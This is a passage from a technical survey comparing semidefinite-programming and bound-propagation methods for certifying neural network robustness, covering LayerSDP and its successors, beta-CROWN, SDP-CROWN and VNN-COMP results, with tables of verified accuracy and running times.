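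The 2022 ratios come from Lan and colleagues, who timed both methods on five images with interval bounds. They didn't use SparseCoLO to merge layers, or Batten and colleagues' custom code for converting each problem for MOSEK. In this setup, LayerSDP took 7,119 seconds per image on 9×100, about 15 times as long as in 2021, and was only 1.7 times faster than SDP-IP. Without merging, this network has seven shared layers and 36,050 agreement equations before pruning. Interval bounds also identify fewer inactive neurons to delete. SDP-IP, which has no such equations, also took 2.4 to 21 times as long as in 2021, so the ratios are more informative than the times.

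The 2026 ratios come from *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, by Boyer, Rambour and colleagues. On their versions of the 9×100 and 9×200 networks, LayerSDP took 559 and 906 seconds per image, while SDP-IP, run on a sample of 30 images, took 6,717 and 48,817 seconds per image. The speed-ups on 9×100 in the three papers are 1.7, 5.1 and 12 times. The split reliably saves time, but how much depends on the implementation.

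FastSDP is 12 to 24 times faster than LayerSDP on the deep networks, but its accuracy is so close to the LP's that the speed is of little use.

### Comparison with branch and bound

Another way to get past the triangle relaxation's barrier is to split the problem into many smaller cases and apply a loose relaxation to each. Wang, Zhang and colleagues did this with branch and bound in *Beta-CROWN* (2021). Their method, β-CROWN, picks an unstable neuron and creates one case where it is on and another where it is off. It then uses bound propagation on each case, with a multiplier β for each split to enforce the neuron's fixed state. As in SDP-FO, any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, and gradient steps on the multipliers tighten it.

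For fixed pre-activation bounds, the best result in each case equals the triangle LP's with the same splits. The strength of the method is that a GPU can process a very large number of cases in parallel. Given enough time it is complete, but Wang and colleagues also used it as an incomplete method by stopping early. They tested it on the same four deep networks:

| Network | β-CROWN, % | Attack limit, % | β-CROWN, share of limit | LayerSDP, share of limit |
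|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×100 | 69.9 | 84.2 | 83% | 82% |
| 9×100 | 62.0 | 82.0 | 76% | 41% |
| 6×200 | 77.4 | 90.1 | 86% | 96% |
| 9×200 | 73.5 | 91.1 | 81% | 46% |

Their figures are for 1,000 images, so the last two columns divide each method's verified accuracy by the attack limit on its own sample. By this measure, the methods are equal on 6×100, LayerSDP is ahead on 6×200, and β-CROWN is far ahead on both networks with eight hidden layers. β-CROWN took about 100 seconds per image on all four networks, while LayerSDP took between 470 and 2,133 seconds of solver time on a CPU.

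Good pre-activation bounds were important here too. For these four networks, Wang and colleagues spent 80% of the time budget computing some of the bounds exactly with a mixed-integer solver before splitting. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, report much lower results for α,β-CROWN, the tool built on β-CROWN. On an MNIST network they call 5×100, it verified 40% of the images, against an upper limit of 90%. That limit and the network's 99% accuracy closely match those of 6×100, which has five hidden layers. So β-CROWN's 69.9% on 6×100 may depend on how its users set it up, just as LayerSDP's 75% depends on symbolic bounds.

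### Solver failures on deep networks

A loose relaxation still gives a valid bound if the solver can compute it. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, found that the solver often fails to do so on deep networks. They trained 35 MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer, five for each of seven depths between 2 and 16 hidden layers. They tried ten images on each network with a randomly chosen rival class, and counted a problem as solved if the solver's upper and lower estimates of the optimum differed by at most 10⁻⁶. Solving a problem does not necessarily prove robustness.

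| Hidden layers | LayerSDP | SDP-IP | SDP-IP without hidden-layer bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 82% | 98% | 100% |
| 10 | 2% | 14% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 66% |

They trace the failures to a loss of strict feasibility. An SDP is strictly feasible if some matrix satisfies all its constraints and has only positive eigenvalues. Interior-point solvers move through such matrices while improving a solution of the dual problem, and stop when the primal and dual objective values nearly agree. If no strictly feasible matrix exists, the two optimal values may differ, so the solver may never meet its stopping test. Small rounding errors can also cause large errors in the answer.

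Ueda and colleagues computed how large the smallest eigenvalue of a feasible SDP-IP matrix can be, using 512-bit arithmetic and images shrunk to 5×5 pixels. On MNIST, the average maximum fell from 2 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers to 4 × 10⁻⁹ with eight. With ten or more layers, it was zero up to numerical error.

Valid constraints can make this worse, because they remove matrices from the interior of the feasible set. Take a neuron whose output x lies between l and u. The quadratic bound of SDP-IP gives

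P[x²] − P[x]² ≤ (u − P[x])(P[x] − l) ≤ (u − l)²/4.

The smallest eigenvalue of P can't exceed the left-hand side. A single neuron with an output between 0 and 0.01 therefore limits that eigenvalue to 0.000025, even if the neuron's bound is correct and useful. LayerSDP's cuts can have a similar effect because they leave no room between P[x] and P[z] for a neuron that is always active. This may be why LayerSDP fails more often than SDP-IP.

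Ueda and colleagues conclude that the bounds on hidden layers do more harm than good. In their tests, removing the bounds barely changed the optimum, but they could compare only problems that all the methods had solved, and the networks had very narrow layers. Their finding conflicts with that of Raghunathan and colleagues, whose certified error rose above 90% without these bounds.

The results also depend on the solver. Ueda and colleagues used SDPA, an open-source program, and rejected MOSEK because it accepts solutions that slightly violate the constraints. MOSEK did return useful bounds for the 2021 benchmarks with eight hidden layers, so a failure in the stricter test may still leave a practical user with useful bounds. Ueda and colleagues also tested one problem on each of four networks from earlier research. The smallest eigenvalue was at or below zero for two of them, but for the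 other two it was higher than the average for two-layer networks in their main experiment. This only weakly supports their statement that the problem affects all such networks.

### One problem for all classes

LayerSDP solves a separate SDP for each rival class, which is nine per image on MNIST and 99 on CIFAR-100, a set of small color photographs in 100 classes. Boyer and colleagues replace these with a single problem. They give each rival class j a variable βⱼ (unrelated to the multipliers of β-CROWN) that is 1 for the class with the highest score and 0 for the others, and minimise

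score of the correct class − Σⱼ βⱼ · (score of class j), with Σⱼ βⱼ = 1.

The exact minimum equals the smallest margin over all rival classes, so a positive lower bound proves robustness against all of them at once. The relaxation adds the βⱼ to the matrix for the last two hidden layers, which then contains their products with the neurons. The condition that βⱼ is 0 or 1 becomes βⱼ² = βⱼ, and the product of two different βs must be 0. Further inequalities limit how far the relaxation can mix classes. The method also drops any rival class whose highest possible score is below another rival's lowest.

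To save time, Boyer and colleagues delete neurons that are always active as well as those that are always inactive. An active neuron's output is a linear function of the previous layer, so they substitute that function wherever the neuron appears. This creates products between layers that are not neighbours, which the small matrices don't contain. The method replaces these products with linear upper and lower bounds, so removing active neurons loosens the relaxation, unlike removing inactive ones. The pruning cut LayerSDP's running time by more than 40% on problems with at least twice as many always-active neurons as unstable ones.

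Their main experiment used 100 MNIST training images and 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, with pre-activation bounds from α,β-CROWN. The table shows how many of the correctly classified images were proved robust, and the time per image in seconds.

| Network | Single problem | Time | LayerSDP | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×100 | 25 of 96 | 5,896 | 41 of 96 | 559 |
| 9×200 | 71 of 100 | 5,054 | 56 of 100 | 906 |
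| CIFAR-100 network | 121 of 139 | 2,091 | – | 72,136 |

On 9×100, LayerSDP proved more images than the single problem in about a tenth of the time. The single problem proved more on 9×200, but took more than five times as long. It also included many more linear cuts, of a kind that Lan and colleagues had added to LayerSDP. When Boyer and colleagues gave the class-by-class method 10% of those cuts, it proved exactly as many images as LayerSDP did without them, and took 3,699 seconds on 9×100 and 12,184 seconds on 9×200.

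LayerSDP's results here are better than the 35% and 42% from 2021, but the networks differ. Boyer and colleagues trained their own versions on adversarial examples, whereas the originals had no adversarial training.

On CIFAR-100, the new method solved a single problem per image in 35 minutes on average, while LayerSDP needed 20 hours for the one image that Boyer and colleagues tried, or about 12 minutes per rival class. LayerSDP's time should grow roughly linearly with the number of classes, because each new class adds only one more SDP, though Boyer and colleagues describe the growth as exponential. In a separate test on networks with 5 to 67 classes, the single problem's time stayed nearly constant, while the time for the class-by-class method with extra cuts rose steeply.

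The CIFAR-100 network is a weak classifier, which got only 139 of the 1,000 images right, and the radius was just 0.001.

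## What was built on the method, and what do verifiers use now?

Lomuscio and his co-authors tightened LayerSDP in three more papers in 2022 and 2023. All three papers keep one small matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers and add constraints to it.

### Cuts on products of neurons

LayerSDP's triangle cuts limit only the neurons' values, which are in the first row of each matrix. RLT-SDP, the 2022 method of Lan and colleagues, also limits the products. RLT stands for the reformulation-linearisation technique, which multiplies two valid linear inequalities and replaces each product of variables with the matrix entry that stands for it. Take a neuron y between 0 and u, and a neuron x in the next layer between 0 and u′. Multiplying their bounds gives three cuts:

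- x ≥ 0 times y ≥ 0 gives P[xy] ≥ 0
- x ≥ 0 times u − y ≥ 0 gives P[xy] ≤ u P[x]
- u′ − x ≥ 0 times y ≥ 0 gives P[xy] ≤ u′ P[y]

Constraining a product can tighten the bound on a value. For example, let x = ReLU(1 − 2y₁ − 2y₂), with y₁ and y₂ between 0 and 1. At y₁ = 0.4 and y₂ = 0.1, the true output is 0, but every convex relaxation must allow x = 0.6. This is because a convex relaxation includes all averages of true computations, and averaging those for inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives this point. The triangle relaxation allows values up to 0.75, and LayerSDP up to about 0.71. Adding the cut P[xy₂] ≥ 0 to LayerSDP lowers its bound to 0.6, the lowest any convex relaxation can reach, whereas adding P[xy₁] ≥ 0 instead leaves the bound unchanged.

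Two neighbouring layers of 100 neurons each have 30,000 of these cuts, too many to add at once. For each neuron, RLT-SDP therefore ranks the cuts by the absolute size of the weight connecting the two neurons. It solves the problem with the top 10%, and if the bound is still not positive, it solves the problem again with the top 20%. In the example above, both weights have the same size, so this ranking could not pick out the useful cut. But on small random networks with 4 to 10 hidden layers, Lan and colleagues found that the first 20% of the cuts gave most of the improvement, and that the improvement was larger in deeper networks.

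With symbolic bounds, RLT-SDP verified 90% of the images on the 6×100 network, compared with 75% for LayerSDP, and 70% on the 9×100 network, compared with 35%. In a timing test with interval bounds, it took about 1.7 times as long per image as LayerSDP on 6×100 and 1.5 times as long on 9×100. The gain may not carry over to other networks or settings, since Boyer and colleagues found that using 10% of the cuts verified no more images than LayerSDP alone.

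Lan and colleagues also tried two much larger networks, with seven hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. On the one trained for ε = 0.1, RLT-SDP verified 82% of the images, and an attack showed that at most 89% could be verified. In the abstract, they present this as an improvement from 0%, their result for the LP. But they also list 80% for plain interval arithmetic, which takes almost no time. Interval arithmetic did well because the network's training had kept its interval bounds tight. The 0% is also hard to explain, because a triangle LP that uses interval bounds can't be looser than interval arithmetic on the same images.

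### Branching and repeated solving

*A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, 2023) combined LayerSDP with branch and bound. The method, BaBSDP, starts from the quadratic ReLU constraint x² − xz = 0. Such an expression can always be written as a difference of squares, for instance (x − z/2)² − (z/2)². The negative squares make the relaxation loose, because a positive semidefinite matrix can make the entry for a square too large but never too small, and an inflated negative square can hide a violation elsewhere.

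BaBSDP takes its squares from the eigenvectors of the constraint's matrix, which has at most one negative eigenvalue. So each neuron has at most one troublesome square, t², where t is a fixed weighted sum of the neuron's output and its inputs. If t lies between l and u, the added constraint is

P[t²] ≤ (l + u)P[t] − lu,

the same form as SDP-IP's bound on a single neuron. The entry can still exceed the true square by up to (u − l)²/4. To reduce this error, the method splits the range of t at its midpoint and solves an SDP for each half, which cuts the largest possible error to a quarter. It always splits where the current solution has the largest error, and in principle it can continue until the bound is exact.

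The paper also reports a rerun of β-CROWN on the same first 100 images, which allows a more direct comparison than the figures published in 2021. The table gives verified accuracy in percent, and the RLT-SDP results come from the 2022 paper.

| Network | Attack limit | LayerSDP | RLT-SDP | BaBSDP | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | 94 | 91 | 94 | 92 | 88 |
| MLP-SDP | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 76 |
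| 6×100 | 91 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 78 |
| 9×100 | 86 | 35 | 70 | 47 | 69 |
| 6×200 | 96 | 92 | – | 93 | 84 |

Product cuts helped more than branching. On 6×100 and 9×100, RLT-SDP verified 15 and 35 more images than LayerSDP, while BaBSDP verified 5 and 12 more. BaBSDP verified more images than β-CROWN on every network in the table except 9×100, but it usually took much longer. On 6×200, it took 3,875 seconds per image on a CPU, while β-CROWN took 190 with a GPU. The time gap was far wider on a small network for CIFAR-10, a set of color photographs in ten classes, where BaBSDP verified 18% of images at 5,315 seconds per image and β-CROWN verified 17% at 0.3 seconds.

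The other 2023 method is IterSDP, from Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio's *Iteratively Enhanced Semidefinite Relaxations for Efficient Neural Network Verification*. A relaxed solution averages candidate computations. For each matrix, IterSDP picks one weighted sum of always-active neurons and requires it to have the same value in all of these computations. True computations satisfy this condition, but it makes the problem non-convex, so IterSDP starts from LayerSDP's bound and solves a series of convex SDPs of about the same size. These raise the bound step by step, and the method stops as soon as the bound is positive. On a small network with layers of 50 neurons, IterSDP took about twice as long as LayerSDP.

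IterSDP verified 84% of the images on MLP-SDP, and 86% and 33% on the 1,024-neuron networks trained for ε = 0.1 and 0.3. The 33% is above the attack limit of 26% that the 2022 paper gives for the same network and radius, but that limit came from an earlier study, which may have used different images.

Lan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that existing SDP relaxations, which their work built on, were "still too coarse to verify deep and large NNs". The IterSDP paper made the same point a year later, saying that the gap was still considerable for deep and large networks.

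### Where the accuracy goes

Brown and colleagues explain the gap by starting from a convex problem with no gap. They represent each neuron by two non-negative numbers, its output x and the difference x − z, at least one of which must be 0. They add a slack variable for every other inequality, such as 1 − a for a ≤ 1, which turns the remaining constraints into equations. The matrix of products must then be completely positive, meaning that it is a sum of terms vvᵀ where each vector v has only non-negative entries.

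This requirement stops the cancellation that makes SDP-IP loose. The products x(x − z) must add up to 0, so if none can be negative, each must be 0 and every term obeys the ReLU equation. Brown and colleagues prove that the resulting problem has the same optimum as the original. The new problem is still as hard to solve, because even checking whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard.

They also show which part of the gap is avoidable. If a problem includes each linear equation together with its square, written in terms of the matrix entries, then every term in the sum satisfies the equation, even if the matrix is only positive semidefinite. Individual terms may still have negative entries. The natural compromise is the doubly non-negative relaxation, which is still an SDP and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite with all its entries non-negative.

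The doubly non-negative relaxation's extra condition excludes SDP-IP's false optimum for the pair ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a − b), which had a = 1, b = 0 and both outputs at about 1.21. In that solution, the entry for the product of 1 + b and x − (a + b), where x is the first output, is about −0.29. Both factors are non-negative in every true computation, so the relaxation requires this entry to be non-negative. At a = 1, it forces both outputs to their true values. RLT-SDP's cuts do not exclude the false optimum, because they multiply only the numerical bounds on neurons and never use the constraint that a ReLU's output is at least its input.

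Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, tried to reduce the computation needed to solve this relaxation. Their method replaces the large matrix P with YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns, and passes the smaller problem to a general nonlinear solver. This keeps the matrix positive semidefinite but makes the problem non-convex, so the solver may stop at a local minimum. The value there can be above the relaxation's true minimum, and then it is not a safe lower bound. The solver's result therefore counts as a proof only with a certificate that no better solution exists.

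The usual certificate is a matrix that is built from the solver's multipliers and must have no negative eigenvalues. With so many non-negativity constraints, many sets of multipliers fit the same solution, and the set the solver returns may fail this test even at the true optimum. Zhang and colleagues therefore search all valid sets for the one that maximizes the smallest eigenvalue.

On 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, the method matched the exact answer in 95% of cases. In tests on wider and deeper networks, the relaxation was exact in all but two instances, and the method found the relaxation's optimum in 84% to 100% of them, depending on the architecture. No suboptimal solution received a certificate. But finding the certificate means solving an SDP as large as the one the method was designed to avoid. The networks were also tiny and untrained, and Zhang and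 colleagues leave open whether the relaxation is still mostly exact on larger, trained ones.

### Semidefinite bounds inside bound propagation

All of these methods add constraints to an SDP. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead used an SDP to derive a better linear bound for bound propagation. Their method covers perturbations within a Euclidean distance ρ of the image, so the allowed inputs form a ball rather than the box used in the 2021 paper.

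Bound propagation works backward from the margin. At each layer it replaces a weighted sum of ReLU outputs, c·ReLU(z), with a linear lower bound, g·z + h. Ordinary methods choose a bound that holds over a box around the allowed values of z. When those values form a ball in n dimensions, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface, so the bound must also hold at many points that cannot occur.

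SDP-CROWN keeps the slope g and raises the offset h as far as the ball permits. For a ball of radius ρ centered at zero, the two offsets are

- box: h = −ρ × (sum of the absolute values of the negative entries of g)
- ball: h = −ρ × (square root of the sum of their squares)

For −ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) with ρ = 1, both entries of g are −0.5. The box gives h = −1, and the ball gives h = −0.71, the best possible offset for this slope. If the ball isn't centered at the origin, the formula has one extra parameter λ per layer. Every positive λ gives a valid bound, and gradient steps find a good one. Chiu and colleagues derived this formula by solving the SDP's dual analytically, so the verifier never has to call an SDP solver.

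Chiu and colleagues' largest network, for CIFAR-10, has about 65,000 neurons. At ρ = 8/255, SDP-CROWN verified 63.5% of 200 images, close to the upper limit of 72.5% set by attacks. α-CROWN, the bound propagation method that it extends, verified 2.5%. The difference is due as much to α-CROWN's poor handling of Euclidean balls as to the new bound. A much simpler method verified 47.5% of the images in about a second. It calculates an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change, by multiplying together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance. Chiu and colleagues had retrained all their networks to keep this limit small.

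The short formula also loses some of the tightness of a full SDP. On a small MNIST network with two hidden layers, a full SDP relaxation verified 53% of the images, close to the 54% upper bound set by attacks, but took about 18 minutes per image. SDP-CROWN verified 32.5% in 2.5 seconds. GCP-CROWN, which adds cutting planes to bound propagation, verified 41% in about three minutes.

A new version from November 2026 deals with networks whose Lipschitz constants are not small. A weight matrix turns a ball into a stretched, tilted ellipsoid. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipsoid in another one aligned with the coordinate axes, which can be far too wide in the directions where the original is narrow. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the tilted shape as a constraint and let the slope g adapt to it.

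This requires a large dense matrix to be positive semidefinite. Checking that at every step would take too much computation, so the method uses a stricter condition that is faster to check. After a rescaling that the method also optimises, each diagonal entry must be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. In convolutional layers most of those entries are zero, so a GPU can compute the sums quickly.

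The table gives verified accuracy in percent for Euclidean perturbations. The first two networks have small Lipschitz constants and the others do not.

| Network | Attack limit | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvLarge, CIFAR-10 | 72.5 | 6 | 63.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 |
| MLP, MNIST | 50.5 | 39 | 32.5 | 44 | 49.5 |
| CNN-small ADV, MNIST | 98.5 | 2.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 |
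| CNN-small NOR, CIFAR-10 | 75.5 | 24 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 |
| CNN-A-Adv, CIFAR-10 | 63.5 | 12.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 |

None of this shows that the approach would help with the 2021 paper's problem. Under the maximum norm, the allowed inputs already form a box, so enclosing them in one loses nothing at the first layer. A proof for Euclidean perturbations also guarantees little under the maximum norm. On a 784-pixel image, the largest box inside a ball of radius 0.3 allows each pixel to change by only 0.3/28, or about 0.011, less than half the 0.026 used for 6×100. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues extend their formula to other norms, including the maximum norm, but test it only on Euclidean perturbations.

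### Verifiers for the maximum norm

The strongest practical tools for the maximum norm combine bound propagation with branch and bound, and increasingly with cutting planes. A cutting plane is a linear inequality over several neurons that removes false solutions, much like the linear cuts in an SDP. GCP-CROWN takes these inequalities from a mixed-integer solver and gives each a non-negative multiplier, as β-CROWN does for its splits, so the GPU can still handle everything by bound propagation.

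BICCOS, a later method, also learns cuts from the search. Suppose it has proved that no counterexample exists with neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off. If δ is 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off, any counterexample must satisfy δ₁ + (1 − δ₂) ≤ 1. The verifier can use this inequality in all its other cases. Another technique, domain clipping, uses linear constraints to shrink the ranges the verifier has to consider.

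The main public comparison of such tools is the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The organisers run every tool themselves on standard cloud hardware, with settings chosen by each tool's developers (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Wyllie (2024) reports in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* that a team led by Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois won in 2024 for the fourth year in a row. Zhang is a co-author of β-CROWN and of both SDP-CROWN papers. His group therefore works on both linear bounds and semidefinite programming, but it uses semidefinite programming to derive linear bounds, and its verifier does not solve large SDPs.

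The main reason is network size. According to Chiu and colleagues, full SDP relaxations still take too much computation for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and GPUs, while bound propagation can handle millions of neurons. They add that the linear methods usually weaken as the perturbation radius grows, because more neurons become unstable and the number of cases to split rises quickly.
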